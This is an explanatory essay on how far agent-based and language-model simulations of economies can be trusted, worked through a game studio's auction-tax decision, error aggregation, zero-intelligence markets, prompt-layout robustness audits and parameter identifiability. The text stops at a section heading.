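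Carro, Hinterschweiger and colleagues (2022) extended this work in *Heterogeneous effects and spillovers of macroprudential policy in an agent-based model*. They again calibrated the model with data from a property website and individual loan records, and also tested a strict limit on loan size relative to home value. They again found milder cycles and a shift of homes from owner-occupiers to landlords, which affected the rental market. They also found that a rule aimed at one measure of risk can change others, so a regulator who adds up the separate effects of two rules may get the wrong answer. *The heterogeneous effects of borrower-based macroprudential policies on housing markets* adds further detail by modelling the Hungarian housing and mortgage markets at full scale.

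### The auction tax as a test case

The studio can use the same steps to decide how much evidence it needs before doubling its auction tax. It has to begin with a precise question, and "What will happen to the economy?" is too vague. Suppose that sources create 6 million more coins a week than all the sinks destroy, and that the studio wants to close this gap. The current tax of 1% removes 10 million coins a week from sales of a billion. The new one has to remove 16 million. If $S$ is weekly sales now and $S'$ is weekly sales after the change, and other sources and sinks stay the same, the studio needs

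$$0.02 \times S' \ge 16 \text{ million}, \quad \text{so} \quad S' \ge 800 \text{ million} = 0.8\,S$$

The plan works as long as auction sales fall by no more than 20%, so the simulation needs to be accurate enough to show whether they will fall by more than that. How accurate that is depends on how close the predicted fall is to 20%. Suppose the simulation's predictions of sales are usually within five percentage points. If it predicts a fall of 8%, the real fall is likely to be at most 13%, and the studio can go ahead. If it predicts a fall of 17%, the real fall could be 22%, and the studio cannot rely on the prediction.

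A mistake would do moderate harm. If the tax removes too few coins, prices keep climbing for some weeks until the studio raises it again. It would be worse if many traders left the auction, because some might not come back after the studio lowered the tax. Deleting a tenth of every player's savings based on a simulation would be more serious than either, because it would be very hard to undo without angering players again.

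The studio can also lower the risk by relying less on the simulation. It could introduce the tax on one server first, where enough players share a market to avoid the problem that Zhang and colleagues saw in small trials. The simulation would then only help decide whether to run the trial, and the trial would provide most of the evidence for the final decision.

The tests depend on what the studio wants to claim.

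| Claim | Tests needed |
| --- | --- |
| Players might dodge the tax in these ways | Agents also come up with the dodges already visible in the logs |
| Ore prices will not jump by 30% | Accurate prices in held-out months, over many runs and with different assumptions about how much players dislike the tax |
| The tax will remove at least 16 million coins a week | Accurate auction sales and direct trades in held-out months, and an accurate response to an earlier change in fees |
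| Crafters will lose more than speculators | The same tests as for coins removed, separately for each group |

Evidence of how players responded to an earlier fee is the hardest to get. The margin of five percentage points comes from months when the tax never changed, so it may be far too small for a month when the tax doubles. Jagex could do better, since it introduced a tax and later raised it, and has logs from before and after both changes. A studio with no such history should not give a figure for the coins removed until it has run the trial on one server.

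Someone other than the modeller should check all this, and the log of assumptions should include every guess that could move sales across the 20% threshold. One such guess is how much trouble players will accept to avoid the tax by trading directly. The AQuA Book also tells analysts to record the conditions under which their results stay valid. For example, if the studio later makes direct trade easier, its estimate of auction sales will no longer apply.

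## When small individual errors change the total

The studio's tax plan works as long as auction sales fall by no more than 20%. The simulation used to forecast those sales will get every player slightly wrong, for example by having one buy ore too often and another log off too early. Modellers who judge a simulation by its totals expect such errors mostly to cancel out, while Xu and colleagues expect them to spread through the market and damage the result. Both happen, and a studio can often work out beforehand which to expect for the total it cares about.

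### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose real players spend 500 coins a week on average, and each simulated player typically spends 100 coins too many or too few. If the errors are independent, so that one agent's mistake gives no clue to another's, the typical error in the average over $N$ agents is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical individual error, here 100 coins. With 30 agents, the number Xu and colleagues used for their market tests, the average is off by about 18 coins, or nearly 4%. With 10,000 agents it is off by 1 coin. The Austrian model simulates almost nine million people, so independent errors hardly affect it.

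A shared error is a mistake that all or many agents make in the same direction, like the constant shift in Zhang and colleagues' simulated earnings, and adding agents does not shrink it. Real cases often fall in between. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error in the average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

With a modest correlation of 0.1, this comes to 36 coins for 30 agents and 32 coins for 10,000, so the studio would gain almost nothing by paying for the extra 9,970 agents.

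Language-model agents are likely to share errors, because one model usually makes all their decisions. If the model is biased toward bargaining, every agent will bargain too much, whatever its profile. Such agents also tend to behave too much alike.

People also share errors. Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, a review of theory and laboratory experiments, point out that the mistakes psychologists have documented are mostly systematic, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. They cite a large Dutch charity whose donations rose by about 11% in the year after the euro replaced the guilder, for no other apparent reason. A euro was worth 2.20371 guilders. Donors who treated it as two guilders, and so halved their usual figure, each gave 10% more than before, and these small errors added up because they all went in the same direction.

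### Small differences between large flows

Some totals are sums, such as weekly auction sales. Others are differences between two large sums, and these are much more fragile.

If each player earns 100 coins a day from monsters and spends 98 at shops and on repairs, the money supply grows by 2 coins per player per day. If the simulated players spend 97, each one's spending is off by only about 1%, but the money supply grows by 3 coins per player per day, which is 50% too fast. With 10,000 players, the simulation would add 900,000 coins in thirty days, while the real game would add 600,000. If the simulated players spent 101, the simulated money supply would shrink by 1 coin per player per day instead of growing by 2.

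In general, if players earn $E$ and spend $S$, a small percentage error in spending turns into an error in currency growth that is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{S}{E-S} = \frac{98}{100-98} = 49$$

This factor grows as a studio balances its game better, because sources and sinks nearly match in a well-run economy. Even if the agents share no error, the simulation needs many of them. To measure the growth of 2 coins to within 10%, the studio has to know average spending to within 0.2 coins. If each agent's spending is typically off by 100 coins a day, that takes $(100/0.2)^2 = 250{,}000$ agents.

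The same simulated players can therefore be accurate enough to predict auction sales and far too inaccurate to predict inflation. A studio that needs to predict the money supply should include money supply growth among its calibration targets, instead of matching earnings and spending separately and hoping that the difference between them is accurate.

### Rare big spenders and averaged players

Money in online games comes disproportionately from a small number of players. Suppose 1% of players each spend 99 coins while everyone else spends 1. The big spenders then account for half of all spending, and the true average is 1.98 coins. A modeller who draws 30 players at random gets none of the big spenders with a probability of

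$$0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$$

If a draw of 30 agents includes no big spender, simulated spending averages 1 coin, about half the true figure. If it includes one, the average is 4.27 coins, more than double the true figure. No single draw of 30 comes close, although the average over thousands of such draws would. The typical error is still about 16% with 1,000 agents and about 5% with 10,000.

Sampling the groups separately helps. In a game of 10,000 players, the modeller could simulate 15 of the 100 big spenders and 15 of the other 9,900, then count each simulated big spender as about 7 people and each ordinary player as 660. Estimated total spending would then be close to the true total. The market is harder to simulate, because when an ordinary agent decides to buy a sword, the modeller has to choose whether it places one order or 660 identical orders at once.

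Averaging can also go wrong when every group is present. MMOAgent describes thousands of players by the centre of their group, which is harmless only if behaviour is linear, meaning that an extra coin or hour has the same effect on everyone. Jagex's original 1% auction tax, for example, was not linear, because it had a cap and exempted cheap items. If one player sold a rare item for 1 billion and another sold a herb for 99, the first would pay the maximum of 5 million and the second would pay nothing. If a simulation replaced them with two average players who each sold an item for about 500 million, each would pay 5 million, so the tax would remove twice as many coins from the same total sales.

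Thresholds have the same effect. If a sword costs 100 coins, and 20 players have 300 coins each while 80 have none, 20 players can buy it. If all 100 players instead had the average of 60 coins, none could.

The Austrian model largely avoids this problem because it uses a single tax rate and a single spending share, so total spending depends on total income and hardly at all on who earns it. That helps explain how crude agents can produce reasonable forecasts of GDP. It also makes the model badly suited to predicting the effects of a policy that moves income from rich to poor.

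Errors in individual beliefs can change the total in the same way, even when the beliefs are right on average. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Rational Expectations in the Aggregate*, compared economies in which each person's expectations are correct with economies in which only the average expectation is. The two typically reach systematically different equilibria. Suppose ore costs 500 coins and will cost 500 next week. If half the players expect 400 and half expect 600, the average forecast is perfect, but the players who expect 600 buy ore that they would otherwise have left alone.

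### When agents react to one another

So far each agent's error has stayed with that agent. In a market, people watch what others do. Suppose each seller sets a price according to

$$p_i = c + b\,\bar{p} + e$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average price, $b$ is how strongly a seller follows it, $c$ is the part of the price that does not depend on other sellers, and $e$ is an error that all sellers share. Averaging over the sellers and solving for $\bar{p}$ gives

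$$\bar{p} = \frac{c + e}{1 - b}$$

so feedback multiplies the shared error by $1/(1-b)$. Take $b = 0.8$ and $c = 100$, which puts the correct average price at 500. If every seller asks 10 coins too much, the average rises by 10, which leads sellers to add 8 more, then 6.4 more, and so on until the price reaches 550. A mistake of 10 coins has become one of 50.

When $b$ is negative, people move in the opposite direction from the crowd. If other players mine more ore, the price falls and some miners switch to herbs. At $b = -0.8$, a shared error of 10 units a week leads to corrections of $-8$, $+6.4$ and so on, leaving the average only 5.6 units too high. Economists call actions strategic complements if people want to do more of them when others do more, and strategic substitutes if they want to do less. Fehr and Tyran note that price competition often involves complements, while quantity competition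 typically involves substitutes. A game economy contains both, so the same level of error among simulated players could distort the price of ore badly and the amount mined very little.

A mistake in $b$ may be the most damaging. If real sellers follow the average with a strength of 0.8 and the simulated ones with 0.9, a rise in repair costs that adds 10 coins to each seller's own asking price will raise the real average by 50 coins and the simulated one by 100. The studio can try to estimate $b$ from its logs, but an update that makes ore scarce raises everyone's price at once, which looks just like imitation.

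### Why people do not correct the mistakes

Small mistakes can persist even if people notice and correct the ones that lose them a lot of money, as Akerlof and Yellen showed in a 1985 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Near the best price, a seller's profit barely changes with price, so the loss from a wrong price grows with the square of the error, while the effect on the economy grows in proportion to the error.

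Suppose the number of coins in a game drops by 5%, so that all prices should fall by 5%. A seller who leaves the price unchanged loses about 0.25% of profit (0.05 squared), or 1 coin on a weekly profit of 400. But if sellers in general do the same, players with 5% fewer coins buy about 5% fewer goods. In percentage terms, the loss to the economy is twenty times the loss to the seller. If the number of coins drops by only 1%, the loss to the economy is a hundred times the loss to the seller.

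A test of how well simulated players do for themselves, such as the capability score for MMOAgent, would give a seller who never adjusts prices 99.75% of the maximum mark, so it would barely reflect the habit that makes sales slump.

The next question is how many people have to make the mistake. John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman took this up in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985), by mixing people who forecast correctly with people who do not. Their result, as Fehr and Tyran explain it, turns on whether actions are complements or substitutes. The formula above gives the flavour. Suppose a share $s$ of sellers keep charging the old price after it should have changed, and the others respond sensibly to the average they expect. The share of the old gap that remains in the average price is

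$$\frac{s}{1-(1-s)\,b}$$

| Strength of following, $b$ | Shared error multiplied by | Gap left if 25% of sellers are stuck | Gap left if 75% are stuck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 5 | 63% | 94% |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 75% |
| −0.8 | 0.56 | 16% | 63% |

When sellers do better by following one another's prices (strategic complements), those who reason well have good reason to stay close to those who fail to adjust, so a quarter of the sellers can prevent most of a price change. When sellers do better by moving against one another (strategic substitutes), those who reason well offset the others' mistakes. A quarter of sellers making a mistake under complements distorts the overall price as much as three-quarters under substitutes.

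### The price-setting experiments

Fehr and Tyran tested this with real people. In one experiment, groups of four acted as firms, each player choosing a price from 1 to 30 every period. Each player's earnings depended on their own price and the average price of the other three, and the most profitable price was higher when the others charged more. After twenty periods, the experimenters cut the money supply by two-thirds, and all the players knew it. The equilibrium average price, at which no player had a reason to change their own price, fell from 18 to 6.

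Half the groups saw their possible earnings in real terms. The other groups saw them in nominal terms, as points that they had to divide by the average price to find their real value. A score of 600 at an average price of 15 is worth the same as 200 at an average price of 5. The best choice was the same in both formats, but a player who confused points with value, an error economists call money illusion, would want to keep prices high.

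Prices fell fairly quickly to the new level with real tables, but with nominal tables they took a long time, and players lost roughly half their income during the adjustment. Fehr and Tyran then had single players face three computers programmed to choose the best response. Prices now adjusted quickly with either table, so few of the players had much money illusion themselves. Players in the all-human groups had kept their prices up because they expected others to, and since prices were complements, that expectation was enough to make a high price sensible.

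In a later study they calculated how long a group of four would take to reach a new price if three players expected last period's average price to continue and the fourth anticipated them correctly. The group needs 11 periods under complements but only 2 under substitutes. If all four players expect last period's average to continue, it needs 12 periods in either case. In the laboratory, groups under substitutes adjusted almost at once, and about 70% of the players jumped straight to the new price.

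That was better than the calculation implied, because if three players in four were slow, nobody should have chosen the new price immediately. Fehr and Tyran suggest that people think harder when mistakes are expensive, as they are when the sensible action is far from what the crowd is doing. A modeller who measures players' error rate in one market and copies it into another may therefore use the wrong rate, since players who are careless about the price of ore may be careful when they speculate.

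In asset markets, errors that raise the price can be harder to correct than errors that lower it. In an experiment by Ganguly, Kagel and Moser, traders estimated the value of a security from a forecast, and most of them misjudged it in the same predictable way. When the mistaken traders undervalued the security, the others could buy it and push the price up, and in one such case the price came much closer to the correct value. When the mistaken traders overvalued it, the others could sell only the units they owned, and the mistake set the price. Players at an auction house also can't sell items they don't own. If an ordinary sword is overpriced, crafters can make more and bring the price down. But a few enthusiasts can keep the price high for a rare item that the game no longer produces, so a simulation has to represent those few correctly.

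### Tipping points

With the simple formula, a small error always causes a larger error of a predictable size, but some economies don't follow this pattern. Foley (2015), in a paper on Keynes and social interaction, notes that when people's incentives depend on what others do, an economy may have several equilibria, and the one it settles in is generally worse for everyone than some alternative.

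In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this with a riot, and his example also works for the auction tax. In a version with 100 traders, one leaves the auction as soon as the tax rises, another leaves once one trader has gone, another once two have gone, and so on up to a trader who leaves only after 99 others. Each departure sets off the next until the auction is empty. If the trader who would have left after one departure waits for two instead, the first trader leaves and nobody follows. The average number of departures a trader waits for differs by only 0.01 between the two cases, but the share of traders who leave falls from 100% to 1%.

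Real players do not behave so uniformly, but laboratory groups can still get stuck in a bad equilibrium. In another of Fehr and Tyran's experiments, the price-setting game had a good equilibrium with low prices and a bad one with high prices and low real earnings. Groups given payoff tables in real terms soon found the good equilibrium, while groups given nominal tables drifted into the bad one. Several players tried to move their groups out of it by charging very low prices for a few periods, but they lost money and gave up.

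Macroeconomic agent-based models contain tipping points too. In *Tipping points in macroeconomic agent-based models* (2015), Gualdi, Bouchaud and colleagues mapped how a simulated economy behaves as its parameters change. The model had a "good" state with low unemployment and a "bad" state with high unemployment. Which state the economy was in depended largely on how quickly firms fired workers relative to how quickly they hired them. Unemployment stayed low over a wide range of this ratio, then rose suddenly once the ratio crossed a critical point. Near that point, small random fluctuations could move the economy from one state to the other.

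These models are simple and do not prove that real economies have such cliffs. They do show that a model with a slightly wrong hiring rule can forecast accurately for years while the economy is in the good state and still be wrong about where that state ends. Before trusting a forecast that auction sales will fall by 8%, the studio should run the simulation across the whole plausible range of each uncertain parameter and look for a jump. If sales fall by 8% at one level of players' dislike of the tax and by 60% at a slightly higher one, the 8% forecast is not very reliable.

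### When the rules of the market do most of the work

There is also evidence that very large individual errors can have little effect on the total. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated a continuous double auction, a market similar to a game's auction house, with traders that had no strategy, memory or goal.

Each buyer had a limit, equal to the good's value to that buyer, and bid at random between zero and that limit. Each seller had a cost and made offers at random between that cost and a fixed maximum. Gode and Sunder called these buyers and sellers zero-intelligence traders. They ran the same markets with random traders not bound by these limits or costs, and with people. They measured allocative efficiency, the share of all possible gains from trade that the traders achieved.

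In a small market for swords, three buyers value a sword at 600, 500 and 300 coins, and three smiths can make one for 200, 400 and 550. The total gain is largest when the 600-coin and 500-coin buyers get swords from the two cheapest smiths, which gives $600 + 500 - 200 - 400 = 500$ coins. If the 300-coin buyer gets the cheapest sword and the 600-coin buyer gets the next cheapest, the gain is only 300 coins, an efficiency of 60%.

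Random traders with limits usually avoid this. The buyer with a limit of 600 bids above 250 in 58% of draws, compared with 17% for the buyer with a limit of 300, so buyers with higher limits tend to win. The limits also rule out a sale between the 300-coin buyer and the 550-coin smith, which would destroy value. Prices settle because the pairs with the most to gain tend to trade early, leaving traders whose limits are close to the equilibrium price.

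Gode and Sunder's limited random traders achieved an efficiency close to 100%, about the same as human traders, while random traders without limits did worse. Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the market and very little from the traders' intelligence. On this view, a studio that programs its auction house exactly and gives its agents the right budgets and needs should reproduce most of the market's efficiency, whatever the agents' profiles.

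Farmer, Patelli and Zovko found support for this outside the laboratory. In *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets* (2005), they tested a model of traders who place orders at random against data on 11 London Stock Exchange stocks. Given the rates at which orders arrived, the model explained 96% of the variation between stocks in the bid-ask spread and 76% of the variation in price volatility.

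### Cliff and Bruten's reply

In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that Gode and Sunder's prices depended a good deal on the markets they had chosen. If supply and demand are roughly mirror images, random prices fall above and below the equilibrium equally often and average out to about the equilibrium price. Otherwise, the average price can be far from equilibrium, and Cliff and Bruten could predict the gap from probabilities alone.

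Suppose every smith can make a sword for 100 coins, there are more swords than buyers want, and buyers value a sword at up to 300. Competition among the smiths should bring the price down to about 100. Simulated smiths that choose prices at random never offer below their cost, so their errors can only raise the price. This limit makes the market perfectly efficient, because everyone who should get a sword gets one, but it also pushes all the errors in the same direction, so they don't cancel out. If the average price is 180 coins, a 1% sales tax removes 80% more currency than it would at 100.

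Cliff and Bruten replaced the random traders with "zero-intelligence-plus" traders. These also choose prices partly at random, but each raises or lowers a target profit margin after seeing the prices at which others trade. Their prices were significantly closer to those that human traders produce. This improvement therefore required a little learning, but far less reasoning ability than a person or a language model has.

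*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* narrows the result further. It repeats Gode and Sunder's simulations and traces the high efficiency to a previously unnoticed rule. After each sale, the market cancels all outstanding bids and offers, and everyone draws a new one. An absurd offer does little harm if it disappears a moment later. In many game auction houses, however, a listing stays up until someone buys it or it expires.

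The limits also matter more than they seem to, because they kept Gode and Sunder's buyers from paying more than a good was worth to them. A player with 10,000 coins can pay 900 for a sword worth 600. Fehr and Tyran add that some double auctions misprice goods systematically. When people in the laboratory traded an asset that paid out over 15 periods, prices often climbed far above its value and then crashed. Everyone knew the value, but buyers hoped to sell before the fall. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, argues more moderately that some market outcomes hold up however unintelligent the traders are, while others depend on the traders' intelligence.

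A studio can find out which kind it has by running its simulation again with random traders who have the same purses, goods and limits. If the ore price barely changes, individual errors don't matter much for it, and a simple simulation will do. This test gives less reassurance about the tax, because the 20% threshold depends on whether players abandon the auction for direct trade. Auction rules determine what happens to players' bids, but they don't control that decision.

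### Changing how a prompt looks

When rule-based agents make errors, a modeller can at least find them in the program. Language-model agents add a new source of shared error, the wording of the prompt. Ye, Cao and colleagues (May 2026) measured how much this wording matters in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*.

The researchers used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose every round whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds, and they repeated each set-up 30 times. Both agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. Only the layout varied, between a paragraph of prose, a bulleted list and a table.

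With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when their persona was written as a list rather than as prose. A researcher using prose would have reported that the agents almost always cooperate, while one using lists would have reported that they rarely do. The gap was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5, about half as large for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and almost zero for DeepSeek-v3.2. Rewriting the game's instructions in moral terms also raised cooperation, but changing how past rounds were laid out had little effect.

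In October the team published a follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), which also measured how interaction changes the effect. It compared games between two copies of a model with games against four fixed programs, such as one that always defects.

| Model | Gap in May, prose against list (points) | Largest gap between any two layouts, October (points) | Change in the prose–list gap when a copy replaces the fixed opponents (points) |
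| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 | 75.2 | +48.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 | 77.7 | +46.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 | 36.0 | +28.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | about 1 | 7.7 | −8.8 |

The layout changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against the fixed programs and by 75 points, 2.8 times as much, against a copy of itself. Three of the models behaved like the sellers who follow one another, and DeepSeek behaved like the miners who move apart. The comparison probably overstates the effect of interaction in general, because three of the four fixed programs ignore what the other player does, so a model's error cannot change their moves. But a simulated market full of language-model agents is much more like two copies playing each other than like one model playing a fixed program.

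Sensitivity to presentation can still be realistic if the simulated player sees what the real player sees. When Fehr and Tyran changed only the units in a payoff table, groups of real people ended up with different prices for many periods. But human players never read a persona, so any effect of its layout comes only from the program.

The team's other test simulated 100 agents discussing AI regulation on a social network, to see whether they would cluster with others who agreed with them. In the October version, GPT-5.2 chose the same action 99.7% of the time after a change from list to prose. But the agents directed their replies and reposts at the same targets only 55% of the time, and the clustering weakened. In a game economy, the equivalent would be agents who sell as often as before but to different buyers, which a check on how often agents trade would miss.

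Tests of the same model in May and October disagreed about what affects clustering. The May tests found that the number of posts an agent sees had an effect and that the agents' level of activity did not, while the October tests found the reverse. The October study used a different statistical method, matching runs that began from the same random seed, but the disagreement suggests that the smaller effects are not yet reliable. The 75-point gap in cooperation is reliable, since it appeared in both sets of tests.

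### An audit on three levels

Ye and colleagues propose that researchers deliberately vary the arbitrary choices in a simulation and report what happens. Their scheme, TRAILS, sorts these choices into three levels, from the single agent up to the whole system. Auction examples illustrate each level.

| Level | What Ye and colleagues would vary | In a simulated auction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | The language model and its settings, the agent's traits, its reasoning and its memory | Replace the model, or let agents remember twenty turns instead of ten |
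| Interaction | Who acts when, what they can see and do, and how an intervention reaches them | Let sellers act before buyers, or hide other players' bids |
| System | The structure of the environment, and the size and make-up of the population | Use 1,000 agents instead of 30, or add more big spenders |

A separate part of the scheme covers changes in presentation that don't alter the simulated situation, such as reformatting a persona, reordering the instructions, or replacing a label with a synonym.

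If a finding changes with the make-up of the population, that dependence may be a fact about the world, and the researcher should say for which populations the finding holds. In the social-network test, for instance, more than half of all interactions were between agents on the same side only when the starting network was clustered enough. But a change caused by the layout of a persona is a result about the program, and the researcher should not present it as a fact about people.

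Researchers fill in an "audit card" on which they state the claim and list the choices to vary. Before seeing any results, they also decide how much the results can change while still supporting the claim. They then run the variations and label the claim robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive. A study that only looks for ideas needs little variation, one that explains a mechanism needs more, and one that advises on policy, like the studio's forecast for its tax, needs the most.

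Ye and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that all empirical methods are sensitive to arbitrary choices. They reply that researchers in other fields have developed routine ways of checking for this, while those who run simulations with language models have not. The second is that such simulations should only ever generate hypotheses. They reply that people already use them to test policies, which requires stronger evidence. The third is cost, and they concede that nobody can vary everything. They advise researchers to start with the choices most closely tied to the mechanism behind the claim, to try several alternatives for each, and to use more than one model before generalizing about language-model agents.

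The cost is manageable for a small simulation. Three layouts, four models and 30 runs of each combination make 360 runs, which would cost $1,800 at the $5 a run that Larooij and Törnberg estimated for 100 agents with a cheap model. Software can reduce the labour. In *Shachi*, Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) divide an agent into a language model, a configuration, a memory and a set of tools, so that a researcher can replace one part and trace the effect on the group. They used it to simulate a stock market's reaction to American tariffs. The simulated market moved in the same direction as the real one, but matching the direction is much weaker evidence than matching the size of the move.

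An audit can also miss errors that every model and layout share. If all of them make agents too willing to pay the auction tax, the forecast will stay the same through all 360 runs, and the card will label it robust. Models trained on much the same text may well share such an error. The studio can look for it in its logs by comparing the average agent with the average player within each group of players. Independent errors almost disappear from an average over thousands of people, so any remaining gap is mostly shared error, and the studio can then estimate how far feedback would magnify it.

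## Whether a correct total shows that the individuals are correct

The average simulated player can match the average real one exactly even if no simulated player behaves like a real person. Suppose a game has 100 players and sells about 10 health potions a day. In one simulation, every player has a 10% chance of buying a potion each day. In another, ten players buy one every day and the other ninety never do. Both sell 10 a day on average, so a studio that compares only average sales cannot tell which is more realistic.

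Suppose the ten players who bought the most potions last month leave the game. In the first simulation, those ten had bought more only by chance, and the remaining 90 keep buying $90 \times 0.1 = 9$ potions a day. In the second simulation, sales fall to zero.

Daily totals contain some information about the buyers. Sales in the first simulation vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 3, while the second sells exactly 10 every day. But weekends and updates also affect sales in a real game, and they could easily hide a difference this small. A log that identifies players distinguishes the two simulations much faster, using only two days of data. The first day's log shows about ten buyers and ninety non-buyers in either case. On the second day, only about one of those ten buyers buys again in the first simulation, while all ten do in the second.

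### Different parameters, the same totals

A parameter is identifiable if different values of it produce data that a researcher can tell apart. Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*, distinguish parameters that even perfect data could not reveal from parameters that are hard to recover from limited or noisy data. Agent-based modellers use the term equifinality for different models or settings that lead to the same output.

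Let $a$ be the number of players who ever buy potions and $b$ the probability that each of them buys on a given day. If the studio knows average daily sales to within about 1, its loss is

$$L(a,b) = (ab - 10)^2$$

The loss is zero for 100 players who each buy with probability 0.1, for 20 players at 0.5, and for 10 players at 1. On a map of the loss, the lowest values form a long, flat valley instead of a single point.

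A modeller who varies one parameter at a time will miss this valley. With $a$ at 20 players and $b$ at 0.5, raising either $a$ to 22 or $b$ to 0.55 gives 11 sales and a loss of 1, so the data seem to determine both parameters. The loss stays at zero only if $b$ falls as $a$ rises. In Bayesian estimation, the same problem appears as a wide posterior for $a$, with plausible values from about 10 to 100, although the product $ab$ has a narrow range.

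Modellers find such valleys in a model with many parameters by using the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its eigenvalues are large in directions where the loss rises steeply and close to zero along a valley. For the potions, the eigenvalues are 400 and 0 when changes in $a$ and $b$ are measured in relative terms.

In *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models*, Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues (2021) applied this method to several equilibrium models and to Mark-0, in which Gualdi and colleagues had found tipping points in unemployment. In every model, a few "stiff" combinations of parameters had strong effects, and the many "sloppy" ones had little effect. Two combinations of Mark-0's 14 parameters stood out, and the eigenvalues of the rest were around 100,000 times smaller than the largest. Estimating the sloppiest combination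 as precisely as the stiffest would therefore take about 100,000 times as much data, more than any economy can supply.

Models with many kinds of households have the same difficulty. *Fast Simulation-Based Bayesian Estimation of Heterogeneous and Representative Agent Models* (2022) tests its method on artificial data from a ten-parameter model, using only the unemployment rate and the interest rate. The method recovered four parameters fairly well. The likelihoods of the other six were flat, so the two series contained almost no information about them.

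### What individual records add

Some facts about individuals have no effect on any total. If everyone spends the same share of their income, as in the Austrian model, total spending does not depend on who earns what, so no series of total income and spending, however long, can show how earnings are distributed across individuals.

*Full-Information Estimation of Heterogeneous Agent Models Using Macro and Micro Data* (2021) tests a model with this property. Each simulated household has a permanent level of productivity, and how much productivity varies across households does not affect any total. The researchers generated 100 periods of national output, along with the incomes and employment of 1,000 households in every tenth period, and then tried to recover three parameters from these data.

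| Parameter | From output alone | With household records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of productivity | No information | Close to the true value |
| Households' patience, which affects saving | A rough estimate | A much more precise estimate |
| Size of the error in measured output | A good estimate | Almost no improvement |

Household records were therefore essential for one parameter, useful for another and irrelevant for the third. They also gave much better estimates of how the poorest and richest households change their spending when their wealth changes, which matters for any policy that moves money between them.

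Reducing the records to averages loses much of this advantage. Average household income gives no information about the spread of productivity. Adding the variance helped, but also adding a measure of how lopsided the distribution is made the estimates worse, partly because such statistics are unreliable in a sample of 1,000.

Dyer, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Agent-based Models to Microdata with Graph Neural Networks*, train a neural network on the complete history of a simulation, including every agent's state and every tie between agents. The network learns which features reveal the parameters, so researchers don't have to choose statistics themselves. In a test on a model of changing opinions, with 20 agents, 25 steps and four unknown parameters, the method gave high probability to the true values after 1,000 simulations. This was a single small, artificial test, but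 game logs are among the few real records detailed enough for the method.

Complete records do not guarantee an answer either. Borile and colleagues studied a very simple model in which two random people meet at each step and, if their opinions differ by less than a threshold, each moves part of the way towards the other. The model's two parameters are the threshold and how far people move. The researchers knew all the starting opinions, every meeting and which meetings succeeded. They could estimate the threshold accurately, but they overestimated how far people move by 10 to 15%, because only successful meetings contain information about it. When they estimated both parameters together, some true values produced a flat valley like the one for potions. They expect these problems to be worse in more complex models that researchers fit to summary statistics.

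### Nine language models and a Prisoner's Dilemma

If the rules of behaviour come from a language model, there may be no parameters to estimate, but the modeller still has to choose the language model, and several may fit the same total. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) tested this against a large experiment with people, putting language-model agents in the places of the human players with the same payoffs and neighbours.

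In each round, every player chose one action for all their neighbours. Two neighbours who both cooperated earned 7 points each, and two who both defected earned nothing. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator nothing. A player with three cooperating neighbours out of four would earn 21 points by cooperating and 30 by defecting. The prompts called the actions green and brown to make the models less likely to recognise a famous game.

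One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. The human experiment also had a control version of each network, in which players got new neighbours every round.

The nine open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, cooperated at very different rates on the lattice. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, and the group used it for the remaining tests. Like the people, its agents cooperated less and less in the early rounds, then levelled off at similar rates on the two networks. The group had picked the best match out of nine, which weakens this evidence. The match was also rough, with simulated cooperation on the lattice typically about 10 percentage points away from the human rate in the same round. The correlation between the two series was 0.61, and only 0.28 for changes from one round to the next.

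The group then calculated how often each player cooperated over the whole game. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of these individual rates.

| Network | People, average | Agents, average | People, spread | Agents, spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lattice | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Lattice, new neighbours each round | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Varied number of neighbours | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
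| Varied number, new neighbours each round | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

On the lattice, the agents varied less than half as much as the people. Some people cooperated nearly always and others hardly ever, while most agents stayed near the average. Giving agents different randomness settings did not widen the spread. Qwen3, the second-best model, also produced too little variety. The agents came close to the human spread only on the fixed network where players had different numbers of neighbours, perhaps because the agents' circumstances differed there.

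As a baseline, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also simulated players who ignored everyone else and cooperated at random, all with the same probability, equal to the human average. In three of the four settings, the distribution of these players' individual cooperation rates was closer to the human one than that of the Llama 4 agents. The random players had the advantage of starting with the right average, but a language model that matches the human distribution less well than identical random players has not captured much about individuals.

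### How people and agents react to their neighbours

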